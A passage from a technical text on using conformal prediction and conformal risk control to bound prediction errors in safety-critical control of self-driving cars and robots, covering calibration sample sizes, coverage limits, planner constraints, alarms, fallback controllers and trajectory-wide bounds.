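The method needs far more calibration data when the loss can be large. Let the loss be the overshoot in metres, and suppose the model never reports a clearance above 100 metres, so B is 100. If the designer tolerates an average overshoot of 0.5 metres, B/(n + 1) alone exceeds the tolerance when n is below 199. No margin then passes, even if the calibration data show no overshoot, and the method falls back on the largest margin available, 100 metres, at which the car stands still. With exactly 199 examples, the observed loss has to be zero, so the margin must be at least the largest calibration error.

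In general, n must be at least B/α − 1. To limit the average overshoot to 2 millimetres, a designer would need 49,999 examples. Counting every overshoot above 10 metres as 10 metres reduces this to 4,999, but a 60-metre overshoot then counts the same as a 10-metre one.

When B is small compared with the amount of data, the method is only slightly conservative. *Conformal Risk Control* tests it on images of gut polyps, where the loss is the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the model misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a tolerance of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The loss therefore exceeded 10% on many individual splits, which the guarantee permits because it limits only the average over calibration sets.

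The guarantee does not hold for a loss that rises again at large margins, and the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the tolerance. *Conformal Risk Control* proposes replacing the loss at each margin with the largest loss at that margin or any larger one. This works if the loss is nearly monotonic, but not if it also penalizes the car for delay. At the largest margin the car stands still and the delay is at its worst, so the replacement loss at every margin is at least as high as the loss from standing still.

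*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* gives an approximate guarantee, which bounds the expected loss by α plus a penalty. A designer could therefore set α below the real tolerance to offset the penalty. But the result also requires a fallback margin whose true expected loss is within the tolerance, and standing still does not meet that requirement if delay causes a large loss.

### How many examples a bound needs

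A finite bound requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1. An interval that splits α equally between the two sides needs about twice as many examples, because each side is allowed only α/2.

These minimums make the bound finite but not dependable. At the minimum, the margin is the largest error in the calibration data. With 19 examples and α = 0.05, about one calibration set in seven would give a bound whose true coverage is below 90%.

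That figure comes from the distribution of calibration-conditional coverage, which is easy to derive if the examples are independent and the scores have a continuous distribution. For each calibration score, the probability that a new score falls below it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The coverage of a bound set at the kth smallest score is therefore the kth smallest of n independent uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution with mean k/(n + 1).

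For 199 examples and k = 190, the distribution of coverage is Beta(190, 10), which has a mean of 95% and the standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points given earlier. About one team in ten would have coverage below 93%.

A team can use the same distribution to choose a safer rank. If it takes the 195th score instead of the 190th, coverage follows Beta(195, 5) and has only a 2.7% chance of being below 95%. The two-sided interval needed this same score for each tail. By adding back the sixth of the margin it removed by ignoring harmless errors, the team can therefore have 97% confidence that the particular bound in the car achieves 95% coverage, instead of a guarantee that holds only on average.

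| Permitted miss rate | Examples for a finite one-sided bound | Examples for a finite interval, half the misses per side | Examples for a one-sided bound that meets the rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 39 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,999 | 2,995 |

The last column uses the largest calibration error as the margin. This margin is too small if all n calibration errors fall below q, the level that a new error exceeds with probability α. That happens with probability (1 − α)^n, so n must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%.

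Simpler formulas demand more data. Lindemann and colleagues give a version that raises the quantile level from 1 − α to

1 − α + √(ln(1/β) / (2n))

where β is the permitted probability of drawing a bad calibration set. With 199 examples and both α and β at 5%, the level is about 1.04, so the bound is infinite. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) advises using considerably more than ln(1/β)/(2α²) examples, which is about 600 here. The exact calculation needs only 59.

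All these calculations assume that the examples are independent. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) builds monitors that predict how close a system will come to violating a safety requirement. For its smaller systems, the paper uses the Beta distribution for 50,000 calibration examples to put the coverage of a 90% bound between 89.6% and 90.3%. But the examples include 50 simulated runs from each starting state, and runs from the same state tend to resemble each other, so the true range is probably wider. The same problem arises if a team cuts 50 clips from every drive and counts each clip as an independent example.

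### Why no useful bound covers every situation

More data make the average coverage more dependable, but coverage can still vary between situations. No distribution-free method can guarantee 95% coverage with a useful bound for every exact combination of speeds, positions, weather and other model inputs.

If the bound had to be right 95% of the time in every exact situation, the car would have to assume practically no clearance almost everywhere. When situations vary continuously, the calibration data almost certainly contain no example from a small enough neighbourhood around any given situation. Suppose two worlds differ only inside that neighbourhood, where the clearance is always 10 metres in the first world and always 10 centimetres in the second. Calibration data from the two worlds look the same, so the method behaves the same way in both. To be right 95% of the time in the second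 world, it must report 10 centimetres or less at least 95% of the time, so it must also do this in the first. The argument works for any situation and any clearance, however small.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) credits earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman with the formal result that intervals with this property have infinite expected length in almost every situation that has no chance of recurring exactly.

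Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all situations. An easy way to achieve this is to keep the overall miss rate at or below 0.5%, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 5%. In general, a bound with an overall miss rate of αδ has a miss rate of at most α in every group with a share of at least δ. This is wasteful, but they prove that no distribution-free method can achieve an essentially shorter expected length. The difficulty is that "every group" includes arbitrary collections of unrelated situations. The result does not rule out better methods that protect only a limited list of groups, and they show that the extra length needed then depends on how complex the list is.

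### Calibrating rain separately

Suppose it rains during a tenth of the car's driving. On dry roads, the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. In rain, the model over-predicts clearance by 0.8 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. A team with plenty of data calibrates on all weather together and gets a margin of 1.6 metres.

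| | Share of driving | Coverage with the common margin | Margin calibrated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 98% | 1.3 m |
| Rain | 10% | 70% | 3.3 m |
| Overall | 100% | 95% | |

In 1,000 predictions there are about 50 dangerous misses, and 30 of them occur in the 100 predictions made in rain. More data of the same kind would not lower the miss rate in rain, because the bound would stay close to 1.6 metres.

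Tightening the overall miss rate to 0.5% would make the margin large enough for rain, but the margin would then be 3.3 metres in all weather. Calibrating each group separately applies that margin only in rain. It also cuts the dry margin from 1.6 to 1.3 metres, because dry driving no longer has to offset the misses in rain. The usual guarantee holds within each group, provided only that the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples from that group.

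Separate guarantees need enough data from each group. Among 199 randomly chosen examples, about 20 would be from rain, and more than a third of the time there would be fewer than the 19 needed for a finite bound. The team can deliberately record more drives in rain, since the separate guarantees don't depend on how common each group is. But splitting by rain, darkness and junctions gives eight groups, and 199 examples for each come to 1,592.

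The car also has to detect which group it is in. If it uses a rain sensor to do this, the guarantee holds for the moments when the sensor detects rain, which may exclude light drizzle on an oily road.

Sometimes the most important group is defined by the outcome. Cairoli and colleagues point out that if 10% of runs violate a safety requirement, a monitor with 90% coverage could be wrong about every one of them. They therefore calibrated separately on runs that satisfied the requirement and runs that violated it. Which kind a new run will be isn't known in advance, so the monitor reports the union of the two resulting intervals.

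This made the monitor safer but often less informative. In a simulation of moving agents that had to avoid collisions, the proportion of states that the monitor wrongly classified as safe fell from 4% to 0.5%, while the proportion it could not classify rose from 27% to 60%. A version that predicted the time left before a violation could not classify any states because violations were so scarce. For one gene in a simulated genetic network, the interval was infinitely wide.

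Another variant calibrates each prediction on the ten most similar calibration states. In a simulated system for delivering anaesthesia, this made the intervals about a quarter narrower and cut the share of states wrongly declared safe from 3.5% to 0.5%. With the moving agents, however, that share rose from 4% to 5.5%. Choosing calibration states by similarity is reasonable only if similar states also have similar errors, which the method does not guarantee.

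Conformalized quantile regression also depends on accurate estimates. According to *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025), more accurate quantile estimates improve its coverage in individual situations, but only average coverage is guaranteed. A network that has learned how rain affects its errors will lower its estimate of the 5% quantile on wet roads, but one that has seen little rain may not. A single correction calibrated on all weather can then leave the 70% largely unchanged. Engineers can combine the two approaches by calibrating the quantile estimates separately for rain. The guarantee then covers rain as a whole, and the network's estimates determine how the margin varies between a shower and a downpour.

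## Using the bound to choose, filter or stop an action

A margin makes the car safer only if it changes what the car does. A planner can add the margin to a constraint, and a filter can use it to reject a proposed action. A monitor can use a calibrated threshold to decide when to hand over to a simpler, separately verified fallback controller. In each case, a valid prediction bound supports a safety claim only if further conditions hold.

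### Tightening a planner's constraint

Suppose the planner must keep 2 metres of clearance and the margin q is 1.5 metres. It then accepts only plans with a predicted clearance of at least 3.5 metres. If the bound holds for an accepted plan, the actual clearance is at least 2 metres.

The bound has to hold for the action the planner selects. Calibration data from steady driving are weak evidence about hard braking, and a planner that compares many actions tends to select actions whose clearance the model overestimates.

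There must also be an action that satisfies the tightened constraint. When the car is queuing 3 metres behind a stationary van, it can stay safe by not moving, but a predicted clearance of 3 metres fails the test. Unless the car can reverse, no plan passes. The guarantee covers only plans that pass, so it doesn't apply to whatever the car does next.

To avoid having no feasible plan, engineers often replace the constraint with a large penalty for violating it. The planner then always returns a plan, but the plan may not include the full margin, so a valid bound no longer implies enough clearance. A better solution is to let the margin depend on the action. A model can predict the clearance between two stationary vehicles almost exactly, so a margin calibrated for such moments might be a few centimetres. The margin is 1.5 metres because the calibration pools these moments with others that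 are much harder to predict.

### Barrier conditions with a margin

With a control barrier function, the tightened condition is

predicted h − q ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

At a clearance of 10 metres, with γ = 0.8 and h equal to the clearance minus 2 metres, the predicted clearance must be at least 5.1 metres. This requirement rejects the action "hold speed" from the earlier example, which had a predicted clearance of 4 metres and an actual clearance of 1.5 metres. The condition also keeps its original slack of 1.6 metres, so if the over-prediction exceeds q by up to that amount, the barrier condition fails but the car is still in the safe set.

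However, the queue problem gets worse. Standing still passes only if γ · h is at least q, which requires a clearance of 3.9 metres when γ = 0.8 and 9.5 metres when γ = 0.2. A designer who chooses a small γ to be cautious and then adds a fixed margin may leave the car with no permitted action in ordinary traffic.

Zhou and colleagues tested a constraint of this type in simulation. Their planner planned ten steps ahead and required the lower end of a 95% interval for the barrier condition to be non-negative at each step. One version computed the interval using conformalized quantile regression and the other using the symmetric absolute error. Both adjusted α as the robot moved. A mobile robot and a planar quadrotor each had to pass a round obstacle under Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a random mixture of the two, with 100 runs per combination.

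Without a margin, the mobile robot failed in every run and the quadrotor in more than half. In a separate test, the mobile robot still collided without a margin when γ was as low as 0.1. Both conformal versions, quantile and symmetric, succeeded in all 100 runs of every combination, and the quantile version passed closer to the obstacle. Under uniform noise, the smallest h for the mobile robot was 0.008 with the quantile version and 0.027 with the symmetric version. For the quadrotor, it was 0.054 with the quantile version and 0.102 with the symmetric version.

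The closer approach, which Zhou and colleagues count as an efficiency gain, leaves very little room between the robot and the obstacle. Their h is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the square of the obstacle's radius. If the mobile robot's obstacle had a radius of 1 metre, the smallest gaps would be about 4 and 13 millimetres. The uniform noise could move the robot by up to 20 millimetres along each axis in a single step. At 95% confidence, 100 runs without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.

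The successes also do not confirm that the intervals had 95% coverage, because a miss does no harm when the robot is far from the obstacle, and the slack in the barrier condition can absorb a small miss even when the robot is close.

The constraint uses only the lower end of an interval meant to split α between both ends, and the equations for that end are flawed. Each end is the prediction plus a quantile of the absolute error, a low quantile for the lower end and a high one for the upper. Since an absolute error is never negative, the lower end cannot fall below the prediction. The low quantile estimates how small the errors sometimes are, so it doesn't show how far the true value can fall below the prediction.

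The conformal correction, which moves both ends outwards, therefore has to supply the whole margin. If the errors are normal and the offsets constant, the lower end starts 0.03 standard deviations above the prediction and the correction moves it to 1.645 below, exactly where a one-sided 95% bound would be. Almost all the permitted misses are then on the dangerous side. The symmetric interval extends further, to 1.96 standard deviations below the prediction, so some of the gain over it may come from guarding only one side rather than from adapting to the situation.

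The lower offset does adapt, but in the wrong direction. It is larger in states with larger errors, which raises the lower end and reduces the margin. The effect is small for normal errors because the offset is tiny. Estimating the 5% quantile of the signed error would fix the problem.

### Filtering a proposed action

When a filter replaces an action with the nearest one that passes the test, the replacement only just passes, so the condition fails whenever the over-prediction exceeds the margin. As with planning, at least one action has to pass, and the bound has to hold for the replacement as well as for the actions the original controller proposes.

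*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for a robot among pedestrians. The filter uses a model of human behaviour to predict by how much each action would satisfy the barrier condition, then subtracts a margin λ from the prediction. The loss is the amount by which the prediction's absolute error exceeds λ. Conformal risk control selects λ so that the expected loss is at most α + β, where β is included because successive moments of an interaction are not exchangeable.

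A limit on expected loss is not yet a limit on the probability of danger. Gonzales and colleagues convert one into the other with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean m exceeds t with probability at most m/t. To keep the failure probability at or below p, the filter must therefore subtract a further

(α + β)/p

from the predicted barrier value. They set α to 0.01 and aimed for 99% safety in each step, so p is 0.01 and the extra margin is at least 1. The robot has to stay 1 metre from people, and h is the squared distance in metres minus 1. With the extra margin, a robot and a person who are both standing still would have to be at least 1.41 metres apart, even if λ were zero. The published algorithm has no step that adds this amount.

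The loss is also symmetric, so λ grows when the model underestimates safety, even though only overestimates can hurt anyone. A one-sided conformal bound with a 1% miss rate would avoid both problems, since it limits the probability directly and ignores harmless errors. It would still need an adjustment for non-exchangeable data.

The experiments compared a filter without a margin, one with a fixed margin calibrated on whole interactions, and one with a margin that a small neural network adjusted to the situation. In 100 head-on encounters, a simulated person passed the robot on a randomly chosen side. In 500 crowd runs, the pedestrians followed a model trained on recordings of real people.

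| Margin | Collisions, head-on | Reached goal, head-on | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted by a network | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

With the fixed margin, the robot rarely reached its goal. It avoided every collision in the head-on encounters, but in the crowd it collided more than three times as often as the robot with the adjusted margin. This may be because a robot that can't make progress spends longer in people's way. A larger margin therefore doesn't always prevent more collisions.

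The adjusted margin gave the best balance but lost the guarantee. The robot violated its safety constraint in 15% of the head-on runs and 53.2% of the crowd runs. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the method missed the 99% target and attribute this to errors in the network, which they had trained to reproduce the calibrated margins by minimising squared error. Squared error penalises a margin that is too small as much as one that is too large, so the network's margins could easily be too small about half the time. Training it to predict a high quantile of the margin would have been more cautious, and a final round of calibration on its output could have restored a guarantee.

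A filter can also switch to a different policy instead of adjusting the action. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this with a learned safety value and a one-sided nonconformity score, which measures how far the value overestimates safety. If the original controller's next action would bring the lower bound on the value to zero or below, a learned safe policy takes over. Switching changes which states the system visits, so the final safety claim relies on a second calibration with complete trajectories of the combined policy, not on the first bound alone.

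### Calibrating an alarm

An alarm needs a different kind of calibration because the important error is failing to sound before a dangerous event. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows how to limit the share of dangerous situations in which this happens by calibrating only on situations that turned out to be dangerous.

For the car, a situation is dangerous if the actual clearance falls below 2 metres when nobody intervenes. Suppose a team has 39 such examples and will accept a missed-alarm rate ε of 5%. It takes the 38th smallest of the clearances the model predicted in these situations, because ⌈40 × 0.95⌉ = 38. If that is 6.5 metres, the alarm sounds whenever the predicted clearance is 6.5 metres or less. By the usual ranking argument, a new dangerous situation has a higher predicted clearance, and so triggers no alarm, at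 most 2 times in 40, or 5% of the time.

The team needs about 1/ε dangerous examples, or 19 for a 5% rate. Luo and colleagues contrast this with standard statistical guarantees, which they say require a number that grows with 1/ε². This comparison overstates the conformal method's advantage, because the exact calculation described earlier needs only 59 examples. The difference between 19 and 59 still matters, though, because dangerous examples are expensive to collect.

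A team can stage dangerous situations, just as it can add drives in rain, provided that they resemble the ones the car will meet. Misses may still come in clusters, for example on the first icy morning of the year. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one such event, but could matter a great deal to the operator of a large fleet.

On driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, the alarm used 50 to 70 dangerous examples and an existing model of how traffic moves. It stayed within the permitted missed-alarm rate, and well under 1% of safe situations set it off. In a robotic grasping task, where the alarm was meant to warn of failed grasps, it missed 5% of failures and gave a false alarm for 11% of successful grasps with ε at 5%. Raising ε to 10% increased the share of missed failures to 10% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 4%.

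*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for cases where nobody can write a formula for danger. A person watches the robot and stops each run that becomes unsafe, and the last state of each stopped run is recorded as unsafe. The method computes the distance from each recorded state to its nearest neighbour among the others, then sets a radius r equal to the distance at the usual conformal rank. The alarm sounds when the robot comes within r of any recorded state.

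The method requires no separate calibration data, which helps when only 25 unsafe runs exist. A new unsafe state can only shorten the distances between neighbours, so leaving it out makes r too large, if anything. The basic score uses only unsafe states. A refined score subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduced false alarms without affecting the guarantee.

The guarantee applies to a whole run, because each unsafe run ends at its first unsafe state. If a share β of runs would become unsafe, at most ε · β of all runs become unsafe without an alarm. But an alarm counts as a success even if it sounds only at that last state, when the crash may already be unavoidable. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the observer stop runs early, or mark as unsafe a state several steps before the failure. For the car, the marked state has to come early enough for it to brake.

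### Why limiting missed alarms does not limit false ones

A guarantee about missed alarms doesn't limit false ones, because an alarm that always sounds never misses anything. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on the grasping task by replacing the score with random numbers. The missed-alarm rate stayed within its limit, but the alarm sounded for 90% to 95% of successful grasps. If a score contains no information about danger, the alarm must sound in 95% of all situations to catch 95% of the dangerous ones.

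With too few dangerous examples, even a good score doesn't help. Luo and colleagues prove that if an alarm has T dangerous examples and uses only the order of the scores, its false-alarm rate is at least

1 − (T + 1) · ε

With 50 examples and ε = 1%, at least 49% of safe situations must cause an alarm. This lower limit disappears at 99 examples, but a few events that the model failed to predict can still make the alarm far too sensitive. With 19 examples and ε = 5%, for instance, the largest predicted clearance sets the threshold. If that prediction was 30 metres, for a sudden cut-in, the alarm would sound whenever the predicted clearance was 30 metres or less, which is most of the time in city traffic.

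*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how much the robot's sensors matter. A latent world model is a neural network that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. In the experiment, a robot arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice, without spilling. One model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper.

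Before calibration, the camera-only model greatly underestimated the risk of a spill. It predicted a probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues then calibrated each model on 50 spills, allowing a missed-alarm rate of 12%. The robot had to stop if the predicted probability reached 2% with the camera alone, or 24% with touch.

| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
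|---|---|---|
| Spills, filled bottle | 14% | 14% |
| Needless stops, empty bottle | 82% | 40% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials. Calibration made the camera-only robot as safe as the other system, but it stopped needlessly twice as often because the camera can't show whether the bottle is full.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a serious problem when danger is rare. Suppose the car checks for danger 100,000 times, and 100 of the checks come before a dangerous event. An alarm that misses 5% of these and has a 1% false-alarm rate will sound correctly 95 times and falsely about 1,000 times. If each alarm triggers an emergency stop, the false ones endanger the cars behind it. A human driver might start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

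Examples of safe driving are plentiful, so the false-alarm rate is easy to measure on held-out data once the threshold is fixed. If the rate is too high, moving the threshold to reduce false alarms will increase missed alarms. Reducing both requires better sensors or a better model.

### Having somewhere to go when the alarm sounds

An alarm prevents a crash only if the fallback controller can still bring the system to safety. Feldman and colleagues tested this with a simulated quadcopter whose original controller had no information about where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of runs. They recorded 25 crashes, set ε to 10%, and compared several ways of using the resulting alarm region, with 50 runs for each.

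In the best version, the original controller flew until its planned path entered the alarm region. A backup controller then steered the quadcopter towards a path that had been safe in an earlier run. This reduced crashes to 14%. When the planner only tried to avoid the alarm region, 32% of runs still ended in a crash.

The difference comes from how each method affects the data. A planner that always avoids the region takes new paths, and any crash on them happens outside the region, where the alarm offers no protection. In the experiment, the crashes moved to the corners of the obstacles. With the backup controller, the quadcopter flies exactly as it did during calibration until the first alarm, so the limit on missed alarms still applies up to that point.

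That limit would allow only about 5% of runs to crash without an alarm (10% of 52%). The observed crash rate was higher, at 14%, but that is only seven crashes in 50 runs. The limit does not cover runs in which the alarm sounds and the backup controller then fails. A safety claim has to add the probability of such a failure to that of a crash without an alarm, and the alarm's calibration data contain no information about backup failures. In a larger set of simulations, the crash rate stayed close to ε · β, which suggests that the backup controller rarely failed there.

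Monitor-and-fallback planning deals with this problem by ensuring in advance that a fallback plan exists. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone described a version in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) and tested it on a simulated taxiing aircraft. The planner uses estimates from a learned perception system, but takes an action only if a fallback plan that does not depend on that system will be available afterwards. The planner's margin allows for perception errors up to a certain size. A conformally calibrated monitor detects larger errors and triggers the fallback plan.

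For the car, the fallback plan could be full braking. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 25 metres, so the car needs 27 metres to stop with the required 2 metres of clearance. It may hold its speed for another tenth of a second only if the predicted clearance after that step, minus the margin, is at least 27 metres. If the margin is 1.5 metres, the predicted clearance must be at least 28.5 metres. Each tenth of a second of delay in raising the alarm or applying the brakes adds 2 metres to this distance.

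If the car starts with room to stop and the margin holds at every step, the car always has at least one permitted action, because it can carry out the fallback plan it checked one step earlier. A planner that tightens only its clearance constraint lacks this guarantee, and may accept a plan that is safe for the next two seconds but then leaves the car without room to stop.

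## Making the bound hold over a whole trajectory

A fallback plan protects the car only if the margin holds at every step, but ordinary split conformal prediction covers one prediction at a time. A car that checks its clearance ten times a second makes 1,000 predictions in a 100-second drive. If 5% of them miss, the car averages 50 misses per drive. To cover the whole drive, engineers have to change what they count as an example and how they score it.

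### Steps of one drive are not separate examples

Suppose a team records five drives of 1,000 steps each and treats them as 5,000 calibration examples. For α = 1% the usual rank is 4,951, so the margin is finite. Suppose also that the error hardly changes during a drive, because it comes mainly from worn tyres or a slightly tilted camera. The 5,000 scores are then essentially five numbers, each repeated 1,000 times, and the margin is the largest of the five. The error of a sixth drive is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 6, so it exceeds the margin with probability 1/6. The team expects a miss rate of 1% but gets about 17%. The misses are also clustered, because the bound fails at nearly every step of a bad drive.

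With more drives the average miss rate is correct, but the team is still overconfident. If it pools 100 such drives with α = 5%, it gets the same margin as it would from one score per drive. The formula for 100,000 independent examples gives a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points for this margin's coverage. The correct figure for 100 independent drives is 2.1 points, and about one team in six would have coverage below 93%.

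Errors in real drives do vary from step to step, so extra steps carry some information. If misses at two steps of the same drive have an average correlation of ρ, then m steps from each of n drives are worth

n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent examples for estimating the miss rate. For 100 drives of 1,000 steps, that is about 990 examples if ρ is 0.1 and 100 if ρ is 1. Nobody knows ρ in advance, though, and a guarantee that relies on an estimate of it is no longer distribution-free. The safe count is 100, the number of drives. As Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, stress, exchangeability then has to hold only between whole trajectories, and errors within one may be correlated in any way.

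### Scoring an episode by its worst error

The repair is to treat each episode as one example and score it by its largest dangerous-side error:

score = largest value of (predicted clearance − actual clearance) over all steps

The team ranks these scores as usual and takes q from the list. If a new episode's worst error is at most q, every other error in it is too. A single 95% guarantee therefore covers all the steps at once.

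An older approach is the union bound, under which the probability of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the per-step miss probabilities. For 20 steps and α = 5%, the team calibrates a margin for each step with a permitted miss rate of 0.25%. By the minimum-sample formula, a finite threshold then needs at least 399 calibration episodes, compared with 19 for the worst-error score.

The union bound also gives the same margin however the errors at different steps are related. Suppose the error at each of the 20 steps is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The union bound then gives a margin of about 2.81 metres. If the errors are independent, the worst-error margin is almost the same, at 2.80 metres. If the error is constant throughout an episode, the worst-error margin falls to 1.645 metres, because an error within the margin at one step is within it at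 every step. Real trajectories lie between these two cases.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, compared union-bound regions with regions from a weighted worst-error score on simulated pedestrians. A neural network predicted each pedestrian's position at 20 moments over the next 2.5 seconds, and the target was 95% coverage of the whole path. Over 100 random splits of the data, the union-bound regions covered 99.5% of paths and the worst-error regions covered 95.6%. With about 600 calibration paths, the union bound has to use the largest recorded error at every step, so a few unusual pedestrians determine all of its regions. In a second test, which predicted the altitude of a simulated F16 jet at 25 moments, coverage was 99.3% and 95.3%. The worst-error regions were smaller in both tests, and the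 reduction in size was greater for the pedestrians, whose errors had longer tails.

Union bounds are still used because they are easy to add to an existing per-step calibration. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which describes a controller for a robot that balances on a ball, calibrates a separate radius for each step. It notes that a guarantee for all N steps would require calibrating each step at α/N, which would make the radii larger.

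Even when a guarantee covers the whole trajectory, it is still an average over situations, and coverage can be lower in some of them. In one simulation from *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026), prediction regions built with a union bound contained all the future values 91.6% of the time overall, but less than 70% of the time in two of the three subsets of the data.

### Giving near and distant steps different margins

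Prediction errors usually grow with time, so the last step tends to determine a margin based on the largest unweighted error. Suppose the car predicts its clearance at 20 moments, from 0.1 to 2 seconds ahead, with typical errors of 10 centimetres at the first and 2 metres at the last. The margin might be 3 metres, and the planner would have to apply it even to the prediction for 0.1 seconds ahead.

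The solution is to divide each error by the typical error size at that step before taking the largest. If q for these scaled errors is 1.6, the margins are 16 centimetres at the first step and 3.2 metres at the last. The last margin is slightly larger than before because some of the permitted misses now occur at earlier steps.

The scales have to come from separate data, because fitting them to the calibration data breaks exchangeability, just as choosing a model on those data does. Suppose a team has only 19 episodes and divides the error at each step by the largest error it recorded at that step. No calibration score exceeds 1, so q is 1 and the margin for each step is the largest error recorded there. A new episode exceeds each margin with probability 1/20. If the errors at the 20 steps were independent, it would exceed at least one margin 64% of the time, although α is 5%.

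Cleaveland and colleagues introduced a way to optimise the scaling. They multiply the error at each step by a weight, require the weights to add up to 1, and use part of the calibration data to find the weights that minimise the 95% quantile of the score. They compute the bound from the rest of the data. An exact formulation needs many yes-or-no variables, but they prove that a simpler program without them reaches the same optimum. For the pedestrians, 50 paths were enough to choose the weights. In the F16 test, using 400 of the 1,000 trajectories to choose the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller, but it raised the standard deviation of coverage from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points because fewer trajectories were left for calibration.

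Pang and Margellos replaced the weights with offsets. Their score is the largest value, over all steps, of the error minus that step's offset r, and the margin at each step is q + r. To choose the offsets, an optimiser selects about 95% of the trajectories in the first part of the data to enclose, minimising the sum of the offsets. On four datasets, the resulting regions were 14% to 17% smaller in total than those of Cleaveland and colleagues. On one of them, a simulation of interacting particles, the optimisation took 0.12 seconds instead of more than 9,000. On the particle simulations, the older method could use only a tenth of the calibration data to choose its weights, while the newer one used half to choose its offsets. The reduction in size was similar on the two datasets where both methods used half, so this difference doesn't explain it.

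For some controllers, small margins at near steps may matter more than a small total. Minimising the sum of the offsets mainly shrinks the large margins at distant steps. The objective of Cleaveland and colleagues is equivalent to minimising the harmonic mean of the margins, which depends mostly on the small margins at near steps. Offsets can also make the near margins too large, because q adds the same amount at every step. If q is 30 centimetres, an offset of 10 centimetres becomes a margin of 40 centimetres. Weights may therefore work better for a car that plans to stop in a queue.

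Both papers measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions, but the car can use signed errors with either method.

### Scoring a temporal requirement

Some requirements concern the order or timing of events, such as "reach the stop line and never cross it". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for these. Its formulas combine conditions on measured quantities with "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". Each formula has a robustness, a number that is non-negative if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not, and whose size shows by how much. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, give the standard rules:

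- The robustness of a simple condition is the amount by which the quantity clears its threshold.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over a period, and "eventually" the largest.

Let d be the distance from the front bumper to the stop line, positive before the line, and let "reach" mean coming within 50 centimetres of it. The robustness is then

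min( largest value of (0.5 − d), smallest value of d )

where both values are taken over the whole run. A car that stops 20 centimetres before the line scores min(0.3, 0.2) = 0.2. One that stops 80 centimetres short scores −0.3, and one that goes 10 centimetres too far scores −0.1.

To calibrate, the team predicts the robustness of each held-out run and uses predicted minus actual robustness as the score. Subtracting q from the prediction for a new run gives a lower bound on the run's robustness. If this bound is non-negative, the run will meet the requirement with the chosen confidence, in the same marginal sense as before.

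Only over-predicting robustness can make a failed run look successful, because the formula already accounts for which errors in d matter. Errors in d itself can be dangerous in either direction, since over-predicting the remaining distance hides an overshoot and under-predicting it hides a stop that falls short.

It also shows when a requirement is too tight for the model. The highest possible robustness here is 0.25, which a car achieves by stopping exactly 25 centimetres before the line. If q is larger than that and the predictions stay within the possible range, the bound can never certify a run. The designer also has to scale distance and speed sensibly when a formula combines them, because it compares metres with metres per second.

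A new formula normally needs a new calibration, but Hoxha and colleagues avoid this for formulas built from a fixed list of parts, such as "always at least 2 metres from a pedestrian over the last K steps". If no part's robustness is over-predicted by more than q, the same is true of any formula that combines the parts with "and" and "or". This is because "and" takes the smaller of two robustness values and "or" takes the larger, and neither operation can increase the largest over-prediction. One calibration therefore covers every such formula without a union bound.

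They compared two monitors that estimate these quantities from images of a pedestrian crossing. One predicts only the current values and then combines them over time, which is easier to learn and gave tighter bounds over short periods. The other predicts the robustness of each part directly. Its bounds were up to four times tighter over long periods, because bounding each moment separately and taking the worst case becomes more conservative as the period grows.

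They also distinguish a guarantee that covers all times in an episode at once from one that covers a randomly chosen time. If a drive has 1,000 steps, a 95% guarantee for a random time permits 50 misses in every drive, while a 95% guarantee for the whole episode permits misses in only one drive in twenty.

### Tubes around a planned trajectory

A tube is a region around a planned trajectory that should contain the actual trajectory for the whole run. The planner keeps the entire tube, not just the planned trajectory, inside the safe set.

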